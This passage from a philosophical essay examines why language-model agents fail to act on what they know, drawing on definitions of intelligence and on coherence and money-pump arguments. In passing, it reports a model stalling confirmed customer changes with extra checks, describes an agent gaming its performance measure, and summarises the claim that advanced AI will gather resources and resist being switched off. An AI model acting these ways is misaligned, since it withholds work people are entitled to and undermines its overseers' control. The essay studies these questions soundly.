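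Three individual cases are easier to interpret. In each, the model walked into a wall although it correctly told the researchers that the way was blocked. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may not have been using that information when it moved.

Further tests suggest that the model's written reasoning influenced its moves more than the information in its activations did. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice every time when it had been less than 70% likely to make the move it would otherwise have made, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% likely. They could also predict how decided the model was from certain activations, but pushing those activations towards a particular move worked in only 3.6% of cases, no better than pushing them in a random direction. They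 caution that other edits might have worked.

It is therefore doubtful that everything a probe can find counts as something the model believes. Many philosophers think that a belief is partly a disposition to act on it. A fact recorded in a book on someone's shelf does not guide him, and we would not call him weak-willed for failing to act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) raises the same problem in medicine. It reports that a classifier reading the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B had a 98.2% chance of ranking a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. These figures measure different things, so subtracting them does not give the size of a gap. The model also might have had the information without any way of using it in an answer.

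### Stronger models

Gemma2 and gpt-oss-20b are much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. The strongest model in any of these studies is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* compared with seventeen fast systems. Most of the fast systems choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, while GPT-6.1 Sol reasons first. For each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked every system what to do next and, separately, asked about facts such as whether the last action had succeeded or what the agent was carrying.

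GPT-6.1 Sol was marked correct in 88% of situations, and in 85% of those where it was marked wrong, it had answered every factual question correctly. These figures make the gap between what it knew and what it did look larger than it was, because some actions marked wrong were just as good as the official answer. The researchers worked out the consequences of the actions marked wrong in three simulated worlds. Among those that followed correct factual answers, 34% were just as good as the official answer in a household simulator, 64% in a grid world, and 96% in a cooking game.

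When a customer confirmed a change in simulated customer service, GPT-6.1 Sol often sent another message or looked something up again instead of making the change immediately. These two habits accounted for 80% of its errors there. If it was trying to avoid making changes without permission, it was sensibly pursuing a different goal from the one it was scored on.

Factual questions may also leave out something that the decision depends on, so the researchers built 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct decision. Each came with four rules, and the system had to apply the first one whose condition held. JEV, a fast commercial system, was right every time when given only a list of the facts. When it had to gather the facts from a record of events, it was right 79% of the time, although it could answer almost every question about those facts. In half of its errors, it skipped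 a rule that applied and used a later one that also applied. In most of the rest, it reacted to a true fact that was irrelevant to the rules.

GPT-6.1 Sol was right 93% of the time from the record, and it made a different kind of mistake. In 60 of its 86 errors, it had at least one relevant fact wrong. Because those errors involved false beliefs, few of its errors here look like failures to act on what it knew.

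Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on a longer task. Each model managed an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks and had to explain its thinking with every order. It had to infer port delays, failing suppliers and surges in demand from noisy weekly reports. Each model identified 84–88% of these hidden problems, usually within a week.

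The models' results differed far more than their diagnoses. Deb and Krishnan scored the results on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that doesn't use warning signs, and 1 is a program that calculates exact probabilities from the same reports the models received. Scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two models did worse than the simple rule. Those two identified problems slightly faster than the others and ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. They seem to have lost money by paying too much for protection.

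But a model that correctly identifies a congested port may still be unable to work out how much to order. The reference program chooses an order by simulating about 200 possible futures, using the true chances of each problem starting and ending. The models had only general information about those chances. Stopping orders until a port clears is expensive when the blockage lasts for weeks, even though it seems sensible, because goods ordered during the blockage arrive as it ends. A manager who stops ordering is right about the blockage but has a false belief about how to respond. Deb and Krishnan describe the shortfall as a gap between belief and action, but some of it is probably a lack of planning skill.

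### Irrational, incapable, or neither

Gemma2's greedy choices are the best case for irrationality here. The model calculated correctly, was supposed to act on the result, and could pick an option by naming it. If it intended to follow the rule and believed that this required trying a new option, it broke the wide norm whenever it chose a familiar one. Finlay would reply that if the model keeps choosing familiar options, it does not intend to follow the rule. Sinhababu could say that the model does want to follow the rule, but that recent rewards in front of it have more force than this standing desire. But nobody has measured such a desire in Gemma2, and a model may write out a rule because it was instructed to, without wanting to follow it.

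The charge of irrationality is weaker when our evidence that a model knows something comes from asking it separately. JEV answers each question about the facts correctly when asked it alone, but we have no evidence that it considers all of those facts when it chooses an action. Someone who would remember an appointment if asked, but misses it because nobody asks, is forgetful. Finlay left partly open whether someone whose intention lapses in this way is also irrational.

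On a second view, these systems lack a capability for execution, which is the separate step of turning a result into an action. *Agentic Large Language Models* takes this view and adds that telling a model to track every variable can help, though it calls this cumbersome and error-prone. JEV fits the view well, because when a short program applied the rules to JEV's own answers about the facts, the result was right 99.6% of the time. The view explains Gemma2's choices less well, because the only step left was to copy the name of the option with the highest value.

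The sceptical Humean doesn't accept that these failures are irrational, or that they must all be inabilities. Gemma2 calculated correctly, and its choice was neither true nor false, so the choice wasn't contrary to reason. The Humean can say instead that Gemma2 is disposed to prefer the familiar, and that this disposition served it badly in games with ten options. The distinction between inability and disposition is still useful to the Humean, because it helps us decide whether to give a system better tools or change what motivates it. The Humean can also call a judgment unreasonable when GPT-6.1 Sol misreads a fact or a stock manager misjudges the effect of a delay.

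### What closing a gap shows

A new prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so if the model then succeeds, it already had everything it needed except what was in the prompt. How much its success proves depends on the prompt. Telling a model to "really go for it" gives it no advice about measuring blocks, so if it then builds better towers, it was probably not using its full ability before. But the model might also infer from the phrase that the user cares more about height than speed. In that case the prompt corrected a false belief about the task or changed the model's goal, and the earlier haste need not have been a lapse.

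Other prompts do part of the task for the model. When *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* added JEV's own answers about the facts to the record of events, JEV's accuracy rose from 79% to 97%. JEV had supplied all the information, but the prompt gathered it in one place. The improvement suggests that JEV finds it hard to gather scattered facts, not that it was unwilling to. In the household simulator, telling JEV its next sub-goal raised its accuracy by 16 percentage points, while a list of relevant facts added only 5. JEV got the sub-goal right by itself only two-thirds of the time, so the prompt often told it something it did not know.

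Training is harder to interpret because it changes the weights. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports that rewarding models for good results narrows the knowing-doing gap. The figures in the table above are for Gemma2 27B, while the main training runs used the 2B and 9B versions, which makes much of the evidence indirect. After 30,000 updates, the share of available options that Gemma2 2B tried rose by 12 percentage points, and the model lost less reward. An extra reward for trying something new raised the share of options it tried from 50% to 70%. When the researchers trained the model on examples of the rule's choices, it did about as well as the rule.

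These results show that a network of that size can learn to explore, but not that it already could before training. The training may have taught the model a skill, made it more likely to act on what it calculates, or simply given it a bias toward new options. An extra reward for trying new things seems likely to produce such a bias, which would make the model try more options even if it had stopped calculating altogether. If a very short course of training were enough to make the model explore, that would be better evidence that it already had the ability.

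The first version of *LLMs are Greedy Agents* reports that Gemma2 27B nearly matched the rule once the researchers made it try every option at the start of the game. The model could evidently choose well among options it had tried, but it was bad at seeking out information, even when, by its own figures, it should have. The tower models showed the same weakness when they stopped at one reading.

If no prompt or training closes a gap, we still cannot conclude that the model lacks the ability, because someone may later find a better prompt. We also cannot conclude that it lacks the goal, because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that consistently fails may be pursuing its goal with too little skill. Repeating the same prompt can help, because a model that measures patiently on some attempts is able to do so, although an occasional success may also be luck. A model's error-incoherence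 is how much of its error varies between attempts, and we cannot tell from this alone whether the bad attempts were careless or unlucky.

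## Intelligence defined as skill at reaching goals

The models that Everitt and colleagues tested measured blocks patiently in one task and hastily in the next. Whether the haste made them less intelligent depends on what intelligence is. AI researchers usually define it in terms of reaching goals. Under some of these definitions, an agent that pursues its goals badly is unintelligent, but under others intelligence is an ability, which an agent can have without using.

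### Intelligence as an ability

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent can do all of this before it acts. The model in the tower case predicted that single readings would be unreliable and identified the remedy. Under this definition, its failure to apply the remedy does not count against its intelligence.

However, Bostrom also calls intelligence "something like instrumental rationality", and most philosophers use that term to cover both identifying the means to one's goals and taking them. If intelligence covers both, the model was less intelligent for not measuring again. The narrower reading, on which intelligence covers only identifying the means, fits his paper better, because he introduces intelligence as a *capacity* for instrumental reasoning. But he sometimes assumes that agents will use this capacity, which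 his definition doesn't guarantee. He writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the true instrumental reasons for its actions, "and so act in ways" that make success more likely.

Bostrom allows, in a parenthesis, that an agent could be superintelligent without having full instrumental rationality in every domain. He may mean that the agent's skill could be uneven, as in a system that designs excellent machines but misjudges people, or that the agent could have skill it doesn't use. Either way, a superintelligent agent could pursue some of its goals ineffectively. He does not say how many domains an agent could fail in and still be superintelligent.

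In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong (who later wrote with Mindermann) prefers to speak of efficiency, the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. His definition is also about an ability, but he is less concerned than Bostrom with whether the agent's inner process fits some account of intelligence. He cares mainly about whether the agent can effectively achieve its goals in general situations.

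"Can" is ambiguous here. A model that plans well but ignores its plan can achieve its goal in the sense that it has everything it needs, but it can't in the sense that a friend can't keep a secret. Armstrong's other definitions don't settle which sense he means. He defines a human-level AI as one that *can* do any task at least as well as an average human, which a model could satisfy without using its skill. But he defines a superhuman AI as one that *would* outdo the best human at almost all tasks, which requires the model to use its skill.

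Armstrong also suggests an informal test of whether an agent has a goal: see if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is one of its goals. A model that builds tall towers on some attempts and short ones on others would do badly on this test. If it pursued tall towers ineffectively enough, we would conclude that it did not have the goal, regardless of its intelligence.

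### Intelligence as a score

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with definitions of intelligence by psychologists and drew from them the idea of an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent. It is a policy that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the probability of each possible next action.
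- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, when written for a fixed computer called the reference machine.

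The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all these environments. Simpler environments count more, as each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight.

Legg and Hutter chose the weights so that agents that prefer simple hypotheses, as Occam's razor recommends, would tend to score well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor and describes the score as a measure of performance in decision making. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and develops a substitute.

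Legg and Hutter say that V stands for the agent's "ability to achieve". But V is the reward the agent can expect if it acts as it does, not the reward it could get by using its skills better. In their framework the two are the same, because an agent is just its policy, and a policy can do only what it does. They do not care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or by looking up answers in a gigantic table. They grant that an agent might have no desire to use its intelligence, but say that its intelligence would then be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

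The score does not depend on luck in a single case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each, "Yes or No?" You say yes to the first twelve and keep each one, but when you say yes to the thirteenth, he shoots you. A less intelligent person who missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Saying yes was still the more intelligent choice, because it was the most likely to succeed given what you knew.

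Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, make the same allowance for luck in defining rationality. An ideal rational agent does whatever it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given its built-in knowledge and everything it has perceived. A man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend is not irrational if a door falls off a passing airliner and crushes him. But if he crosses a busy road without looking, not having seen the lorry doesn't excuse him, because looking would have improved his prospects. The tower builder makes the same kind of mistake by neglecting the second reading.

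The performance measure comes from outside the agent. Russell and Norvig do not let agents judge their own success, because people who fail to get something often say that they never wanted it. A designer might score a vacuum cleaner by the dirt it collects in an eight-hour shift, though a clever machine could then raise its score by bringing in dirt every morning and cleaning it up. The agent does not have to represent the measure. A calculator can find square roots perfectly without containing a description of a good answer.

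By both definitions, an agent that pursues its assigned goal less effectively than it might is deficient, in intelligence for Legg and Hutter and in rationality for Russell and Norvig. Russell and Norvig excuse agents for what they cannot perceive and for actions they cannot perform. They do not excuse a chess program that is too slow to find the best move, because the program is still able to make that move. Russell and Subramanian do excuse such a program under bounded optimality, which they proposed in the same year.

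### A clumsy agent and a careless one

Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, the agent has to state the height of a block, and in the second, it has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. If the shortest programs for these environments are two and three bits long, respectively, their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. Real programs would be far longer, but only the difference in length matters here.

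The clumsy agent does as well as it can. It takes plenty of readings in both environments but is bad at combining them. The careless agent combines readings well, and it uses this skill when it has one block to measure. When it has a tower to build, it works out that it should measure again but does not do so.

| | Weight | Clumsy agent's reward | Careless agent's reward | Careless agent's reward if it used its skill |
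|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring a block | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Building a tower | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score | | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.3 |

The clumsy agent scores 0.6/4 + 0.6/8 = 0.225, and the careless agent scores 0.8/4 + 0.2/8 = 0.225, so Legg and Hutter would have to call them equally intelligent. On Bostrom's definition, the careless agent is more intelligent because it reasons better in both environments. Armstrong would agree if by "can" he means what an agent has the skill to do.

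The tie depends on the reference machine. On a machine where the tower environment had the shorter program, the two weights would swap. The clumsy agent would still score 0.225, but the careless one would drop to 0.8/8 + 0.2/4 = 0.15, though neither agent's skill would have changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

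Legg and Hutter could reply that two environments are too few. The full sum includes environments in which someone urges the careless agent to take its time, or in which it loses its reward for hurrying. If it measures patiently there, its score goes up. Any ability that an agent uses in some environment therefore counts to some extent towards its full score, and only abilities it never uses are left out. This is a good reply to the complaint that the measure ignores ability, but the score remains ambiguous, because an agent that does its best everywhere can get the same total as a more skilful one that often doesn't.

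The total also doesn't show whether the careless agent wants something other than the reward, such as a quick finish. Legg and Hutter rule this out by stipulating that every agent's goal is to maximise its reward. They took the idea from animal experiments, where researchers can't explain a task and have to guide the animal with food. They note that such experiments don't separate solving a task from finding out what the task is.

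Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, show how much depends on the stipulation. They allow negative rewards, or punishments, and give each agent a "dual" that acts as the agent would if it mistook every reward for a punishment of the same size, and vice versa. The dual is as ingenious at getting punished as the original is at getting rewarded. If the reference machine treats rewards and punishments symmetrically, the dual's score is the negative of the original's, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0.

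An agent that reliably finds the worst outcome has to understand its surroundings as well as one that finds the best, so on a capacity definition the two are equally intelligent. Alexander and Hutter admit in a footnote that measuring intelligence by average performance may conflict with some everyday uses of the word, and they consider using the absolute value of the score instead. That would give an agent and its dual the same score. But an agent that ignored rewards to prove theorems would still score 0, however good its proofs were.

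### When the question disappears

If intelligence is skill at reaching goals, we cannot ask whether the tower builder was irrational or only less intelligent, because both would mean that its expected result was worse than the best one available.

The clumsy and careless agents still differ in what would improve them. The clumsy one needs practice in averaging, while the careless one might need only encouragement. Defining intelligence as performance settles how to use two words, but not what caused the failure. Someone who adopts that definition can still describe the difference between the agents, but has to use other words for it, such as "effort" or "motivation".

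Defining intelligence as skill at reaching goals also leaves the philosophers' dispute unresolved. Korsgaard and Finlay disagree about agents that have an end and believe that some means is necessary for it. Legg and Hutter's formula includes only actions and the rewards that follow them, not ends or beliefs. For Russell and Norvig, the goal may exist only in the designer's mind, so a vacuum cleaner with no end of its own can fall short of ideal rationality, and calling it irrational then only criticizes how well the product works.

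If intelligence is a capacity, an intelligent agent can fail to act on it. The agent may have had another goal, lacked an ability that the definition leaves out, or broken the instrumental norm, if there is one. The three skills that Bostrom lists all come before action, so on his definition Gemma2 27B is no less intelligent when it calculates the right option and picks another. Armstrong speaks of solving problems effectively, which arguably includes carrying out the solution. On his definition, the same choice might show a lack of intelligence if the model could not reliably turn its results into actions.

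A capacity definition is harder to apply, because we have to decide which of an agent's habits to count as limits on what it can do. But Legg and Hutter's objection that unused intelligence is unobservable holds only if the agent never uses its intelligence. The careless agent shows its skill every time it measures a single block. Unused skill can also matter in practice. If someone finds a prompt that makes the careless agent patient, its score will rise from 0.225 to 0.3 without the agent learning anything, while the clumsy agent's score will stay the same.

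Armstrong's mention of limited resources raises the question of whether a small machine that does well for its size is more intelligent than a large one that does slightly better. Legg and Hutter think not. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They would rather measure efficiency separately, as the intelligence an agent achieves for the computing power it uses.

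### Planning without wanting

A critic might object that Bostrom cannot define intelligence as means-ends reasoning and still keep it separate from motivation. Such reasoning starts from an end, which is something the agent wants. An agent with no desires would have no means to look for, so the definition seems to include motivation in intelligence. Bostrom could instead define intelligence as whatever produces beliefs but not desires, but then the two would be separate only by definition.

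Bostrom's account contains the reply that an agent can search for the best plan for reaching any goal. The search needs a goal, but the agent need not want it. A chess player looks for her opponent's best move while hoping that he will miss it. A detective can work out how to rob a bank without being tempted to. A route planner finds the fastest way to the airport without wanting to go there. In each case, the reasoning ends in a belief about what would bring about a result. Hume would have counted this as ordinary reasoning about causes, and Korsgaard's imaginary being, who works out the means to her ends but is not moved by them, is very good at it.

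The objection does show that the reply leaves out what starts the search, chooses which problems deserve attention, and decides when to stop. A user does these things for the route planner, but an agent that worked alone for months would need some motivation of its own, or something that did the same job. A chess player who doesn't care about the game will probably not look many moves ahead. This shows that an independent agent needs some goal to use its intelligence, but not that the goal is part of the intelligence or that it has to be any particular goal.

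The objection is correct about Legg and Hutter's measure, since a policy that ignores rewards scores badly on it however well the policy reasons. Legg and Hutter would not see this as a flaw, because they are interested in intelligence only when an agent has an objective and actively pursues it.

Bostrom accepts that goals need some connection with action. He writes that for an agent to have a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be "functionally integrated" with its decision-making processes. If so, a planner that found excellent ways to build towers, but whose plans never affected its decisions, could be highly intelligent without having the goal of building a tower.

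## Coherence arguments and what incoherence shows

An agent can plan well, act on its plans, and still do badly by its own standards because its preferences are inconsistent. In one explanation of the tower case, the model's preferences were circular. Someone who knew an agent had circular preferences could take its money and give it nothing in return.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent has ten coins and an item called A. It prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and it will pay one coin to swap an item for one it prefers. A trader makes it three offers.

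| Offer the agent accepts | Item it then holds | Coins left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| B, for A and a coin | B | 9 |
| C, for B and a coin | C | 8 |
| A, for C and a coin | A | 7 |

The agent is back where it started but has three fewer coins. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the trader can repeat the offers until the agent has no coins left.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) imagines paying a penny to swap a mushroom pizza slice for pineapple, then swapping pineapple for onion, and then onion for mushroom. This leaves him with the slice he started with and a penny less. He also repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which the loss is time. Someone who would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose will spend a lot of time in taxis.

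Circular preferences can arise from comparisons that each seem sensible. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with an example from 1955, in which a dean has offered someone a full professorship at $5,000. In return for a $20 bribe, the dean replaces it with an assistant professorship at $6,000. Suppose there is also a post of middle rank at $5,500, and the candidate chooses by rank when salaries are $500 apart and by salary when they are $1,000 apart. The candidate will then prefer the full professorship to the middle post, the middle post to the assistant professorship, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. The dean can collect a bribe for each swap until the candidate is back at the full professorship, and then start again.

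The pumped agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. It could have refused every offer and kept its coins. Yudkowsky gives an example in which nobody's preferences are openly circular. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she would have done better not to trade, whatever an orange is worth to her. Her trades don't fit any single exchange rate, because she gave four apples for each orange she bought and got only two and three apples for the oranges she sold.

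Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent gets as much of what it wants as it can, we must be able to view it as assigning consistent relative values to those things. This conclusion does not depend on a trader exploiting the agent. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives might spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for one child and turn down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. He could save more lives by moving the money. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he would be horrified to name one.

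When outcomes are uncertain, the corresponding standard is expected utility, which is the sum of the values an agent puts on an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) sets out the argument that many writers on AI safety have built on these ideas.

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
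2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility.

These writers usually add that such systems will probably gather resources and resist being switched off.

### Looking ahead

The money pump works only if the agent values the coins it pays and considers each offer separately. An agent that doesn't value the coins has lost nothing it cares about.

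Suppose the agent knows that the trader will make these three offers, once each, and works backwards. If it holds C at the last offer, it will swap C for A. Accepting C therefore leads to A and seven coins, while refusing C leaves it with B and nine. It prefers B to A and more coins to fewer, so it will refuse C. The first offer is then a choice between A with ten coins and B with nine, and it takes B. Its preferences are still circular, but it has paid one coin for something it wanted and has not been pumped.

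Philosophers have designed other pumps that are supposed to work on agents who know all the offers in advance. Even if these succeed, we would need to show more than that circular preferences are costly. According to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences among gambles meet four conditions:

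- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them.

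Money pump arguments are meant to show that an agent that violates one of the theorem's conditions will lose money as a result. They are separate from the theorem itself, which does not involve losses or traders.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The conclusion that an AI will act as if it maximises expected utility may also tell us very little. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows how to construct a utility function that fits any agent:

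U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The history h is everything that has happened so far. The agent scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so the agent maximises U. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same kind of function when they paired a policy with a perfect planner.

Under this function, the pumped agent wanted every swap it made. A less artificial possibility is that the agent wanted to hold each item in turn, just as Arnold wanted to go round the rooms of the spa and paid to do so. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not pumped her, because she wanted to visit Paris and come back.

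Shah describes a robot that only twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". Both maximise a utility function of this kind, yet neither seems to pursue a goal, and it is hard to say what a trader could take from them. So showing that a system maximises *some* utility function does not show that it will seek power, or even that it has goals in the ordinary sense.

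Shah suggests that such an agent might even be intelligent. It might predict the future accurately and know how to bring about different outcomes, without this knowledge affecting what it did. This would be an extreme version of the knowing-doing gap. He agrees that nobody would want to build such an agent, but that is a fact about people, and we cannot prove it from the mathematics of preference. He also expects most systems that store an explicit utility function to be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

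### Preferences with gaps

Thornley argues that the first premise of the argument is false. He examines the theorems cited for it and finds that none shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Some, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, are not about dominated strategies, and others concern only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

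Completeness requires more than being able to choose between any two options. An agent can lack a preference between them in two ways, and completeness allows only one of these, indifference. Thornley illustrates indifference with two pots of ten dollars each. If an agent is indifferent between them, adding a dollar to one will make the agent prefer it. He illustrates the other way with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who prefers neither may still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, which shows that they were not indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one cannot be represented as maximising expected utility. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such gaps are common in ordinary life. The standard theory nonetheless counts anyone who has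 them as irrational.

An agent with a gap can lose money. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It may swap both for the album, since it does not prefer them to the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to the egg. It has then lost the dollar. But its preferences did not force it to make either swap, whereas the agent with circular preferences strictly preferred what it was offered each time.

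Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. This policy prevents the loss, because an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar will refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

He also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose later between Y and Z. Because it planned ahead, it would have taken X if it preferred X to both Y and Z. Now suppose it prefers X to Y, so the policy requires it to choose Z. This would conflict with its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z, and it would not have turned down X.

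One drawback is that the agent has to remember what it turned down. Its choice between the egg and the album now depends on its past, and someone who saw only that choice might think it preferred the album. The policy still does not amount to a fixed ranking of the two, because the agent would have been free to take the egg if it had started with only the album. This answers the possible objection that the agent has in effect completed its preferences by adopting the policy.

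In the discussion under Thornley's post, Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can always state how much it would pay to move from one possible world to another. If it would never pay more than it received over a series of moves that ends where it began, its preferences cannot be circular. Thornley accepts the theorem but points out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is much less than the four conditions require. The theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent must have a price for every move. Shah grants that no theorem meets Thornley's definition, though he finds the definition odd. More importantly, they agree that we need a separate argument to show that an AI will have goals at all.

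Harris summarises *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), in which the philosopher Adam Bales argues that three claims are false: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Thornley's case is relevant to the second claim and Shah's to the third.

Continuity raises a further problem for the second claim. An agent might fear some disaster so much that it would not accept any risk of it, however small, in return for a minor benefit. This agent violates continuity, and it would pay a penny to avoid a one per cent risk of the disaster, or a one in a billion risk. A trader who sells it this protection does not cause it a certain loss, because it gets the extra safety it wanted, though we may think it overcautious.

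### Irrational by its own lights

Thornley notes that philosophers such as Gustafsson use money pumps to argue that rationality requires certain preferences, while AI researchers use them to predict that advanced systems will have those preferences.

The philosophers use the money pump to criticise the agent. The agent values its coins and has given three of them away for nothing, so it seems irrational by its own standards. An instrumentalist cannot criticise it for preferring B to A, or for any other single preference, and Yudkowsky does not do so either. He points out that there are six ways to rank three pizza toppings, and that any of them would stop the loss.

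Each swap was an effective way for the agent to get something it preferred to what it had. The fault appears only when we look at all three together, because refusing every offer would have left the agent with A and ten coins, which it prefers to A and seven. If the agent knew what the trader would offer and could have worked out that refusing was better, it neglected an easy means of keeping its coins, and the instrumentalist can criticise it just as he would the tower builder. If it did not know the offers, it lacked information, and if it could not work out that refusing was better, it lacked skill. Thornley makes a similar point about preferential gaps, where a loss due to ignorance or poor reasoning need not be the fault of the agent's preferences.

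But some agents with circular preferences never meet a trader who could exploit them, so they lose nothing. An instrumentalist whose only rule is to take effective means therefore has no grounds for calling them irrational. That would take a further requirement that preferences fit together, like the one Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe. A money pump can show why it is usually wise to meet that requirement, but not that failing to meet it is always irrational.

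The sceptical Humean rejects the coherence requirement because preferences cannot be true or false. Hume found nothing contrary to reason in choosing an acknowledged lesser good, so he would say the same of an agent that knowingly swaps A for B, B for C, and C for A with a trader. The agent would be open to rational correction only if it had made a false judgment, such as that the trader would stop after the second swap.

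The phrase "by its own lights" is also hard to apply to an incoherent agent. Grace says in a footnote that it is unclear whether a genuinely incoherent creature should want to reform. Suppose the agent holds B, and someone offers to remove its preference for C over B. Accepting would break the circle and save it coins, which it likes. But it currently prefers C to B, so it may not want to lose the chance of getting C. Any consistent ranking would save it money, but it has no consistent ranking of its own to use in choosing one.

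### Why agents might become coherent anyway

The prediction that capable agents will become coherent does not depend on whether incoherence breaks a rule of reason, because an agent that keeps giving up resources for nothing will run out of them either way. A sceptical Humean can therefore accept the prediction, just as Hume, as Millgram reads him, can accept that evolution favours creatures whose desires respond to information about means.

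Grace describes three ways incoherence might tend to disappear. An agent that notices it is wasting resources may change its preferences. The people or selection processes that produce agents may favour the less wasteful ones. And coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Training could be a selection process of the second kind. If developers reward a model for what it has at the end of a task, training will penalise a policy of spending resources only to end up where it started. But this pressure applies only to choices that come up in training and affect the reward.

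Grace accepts Shah's point that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but she thinks that whether an agent is actually coherent depends on its beliefs and preferences, not only on whether an observer could justify its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, when it could have had one for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that values this exact sequence. But if the program's actual goals are to get its user a good membership and to save money, and it weighs these differently in each choice, it has a reason to change.

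Grace compares two couples in parked cars to show that preferences can be real without appearing in behaviour. One couple are happy where they are. The other couple are stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. We expect the second couple to settle their disagreement and drive off. Likewise, if we could find conflicting preferences inside an AI, we might expect its behaviour to change even if we could rationalise everything it had done so far. For a language model, however, we would first have to find the preferences, which is as hard as finding its goals.

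Agents that become more coherent might still become more like the twitching robot than like a determined builder. AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, therefore separates the question of how coherent agents behave from whether agents will become coherent. Grace thinks an agent that becomes more coherent will usually still want roughly what it wanted before. Her example is a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly twelve blue ones than to start wanting one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then pursue red and blue balls more effectively, because it will no longer work against itself.

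This seems a good reason to expect some movement towards goal-directedness, but it does not show how much. Grace herself points out that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made humans coherent. An AI might be able to change its preferences more easily than we can, or it might have nothing like preferences. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), Hadshar quotes a researcher who expected more capable systems to be at least somewhat more goal-directed, but was very uncertain how much more.

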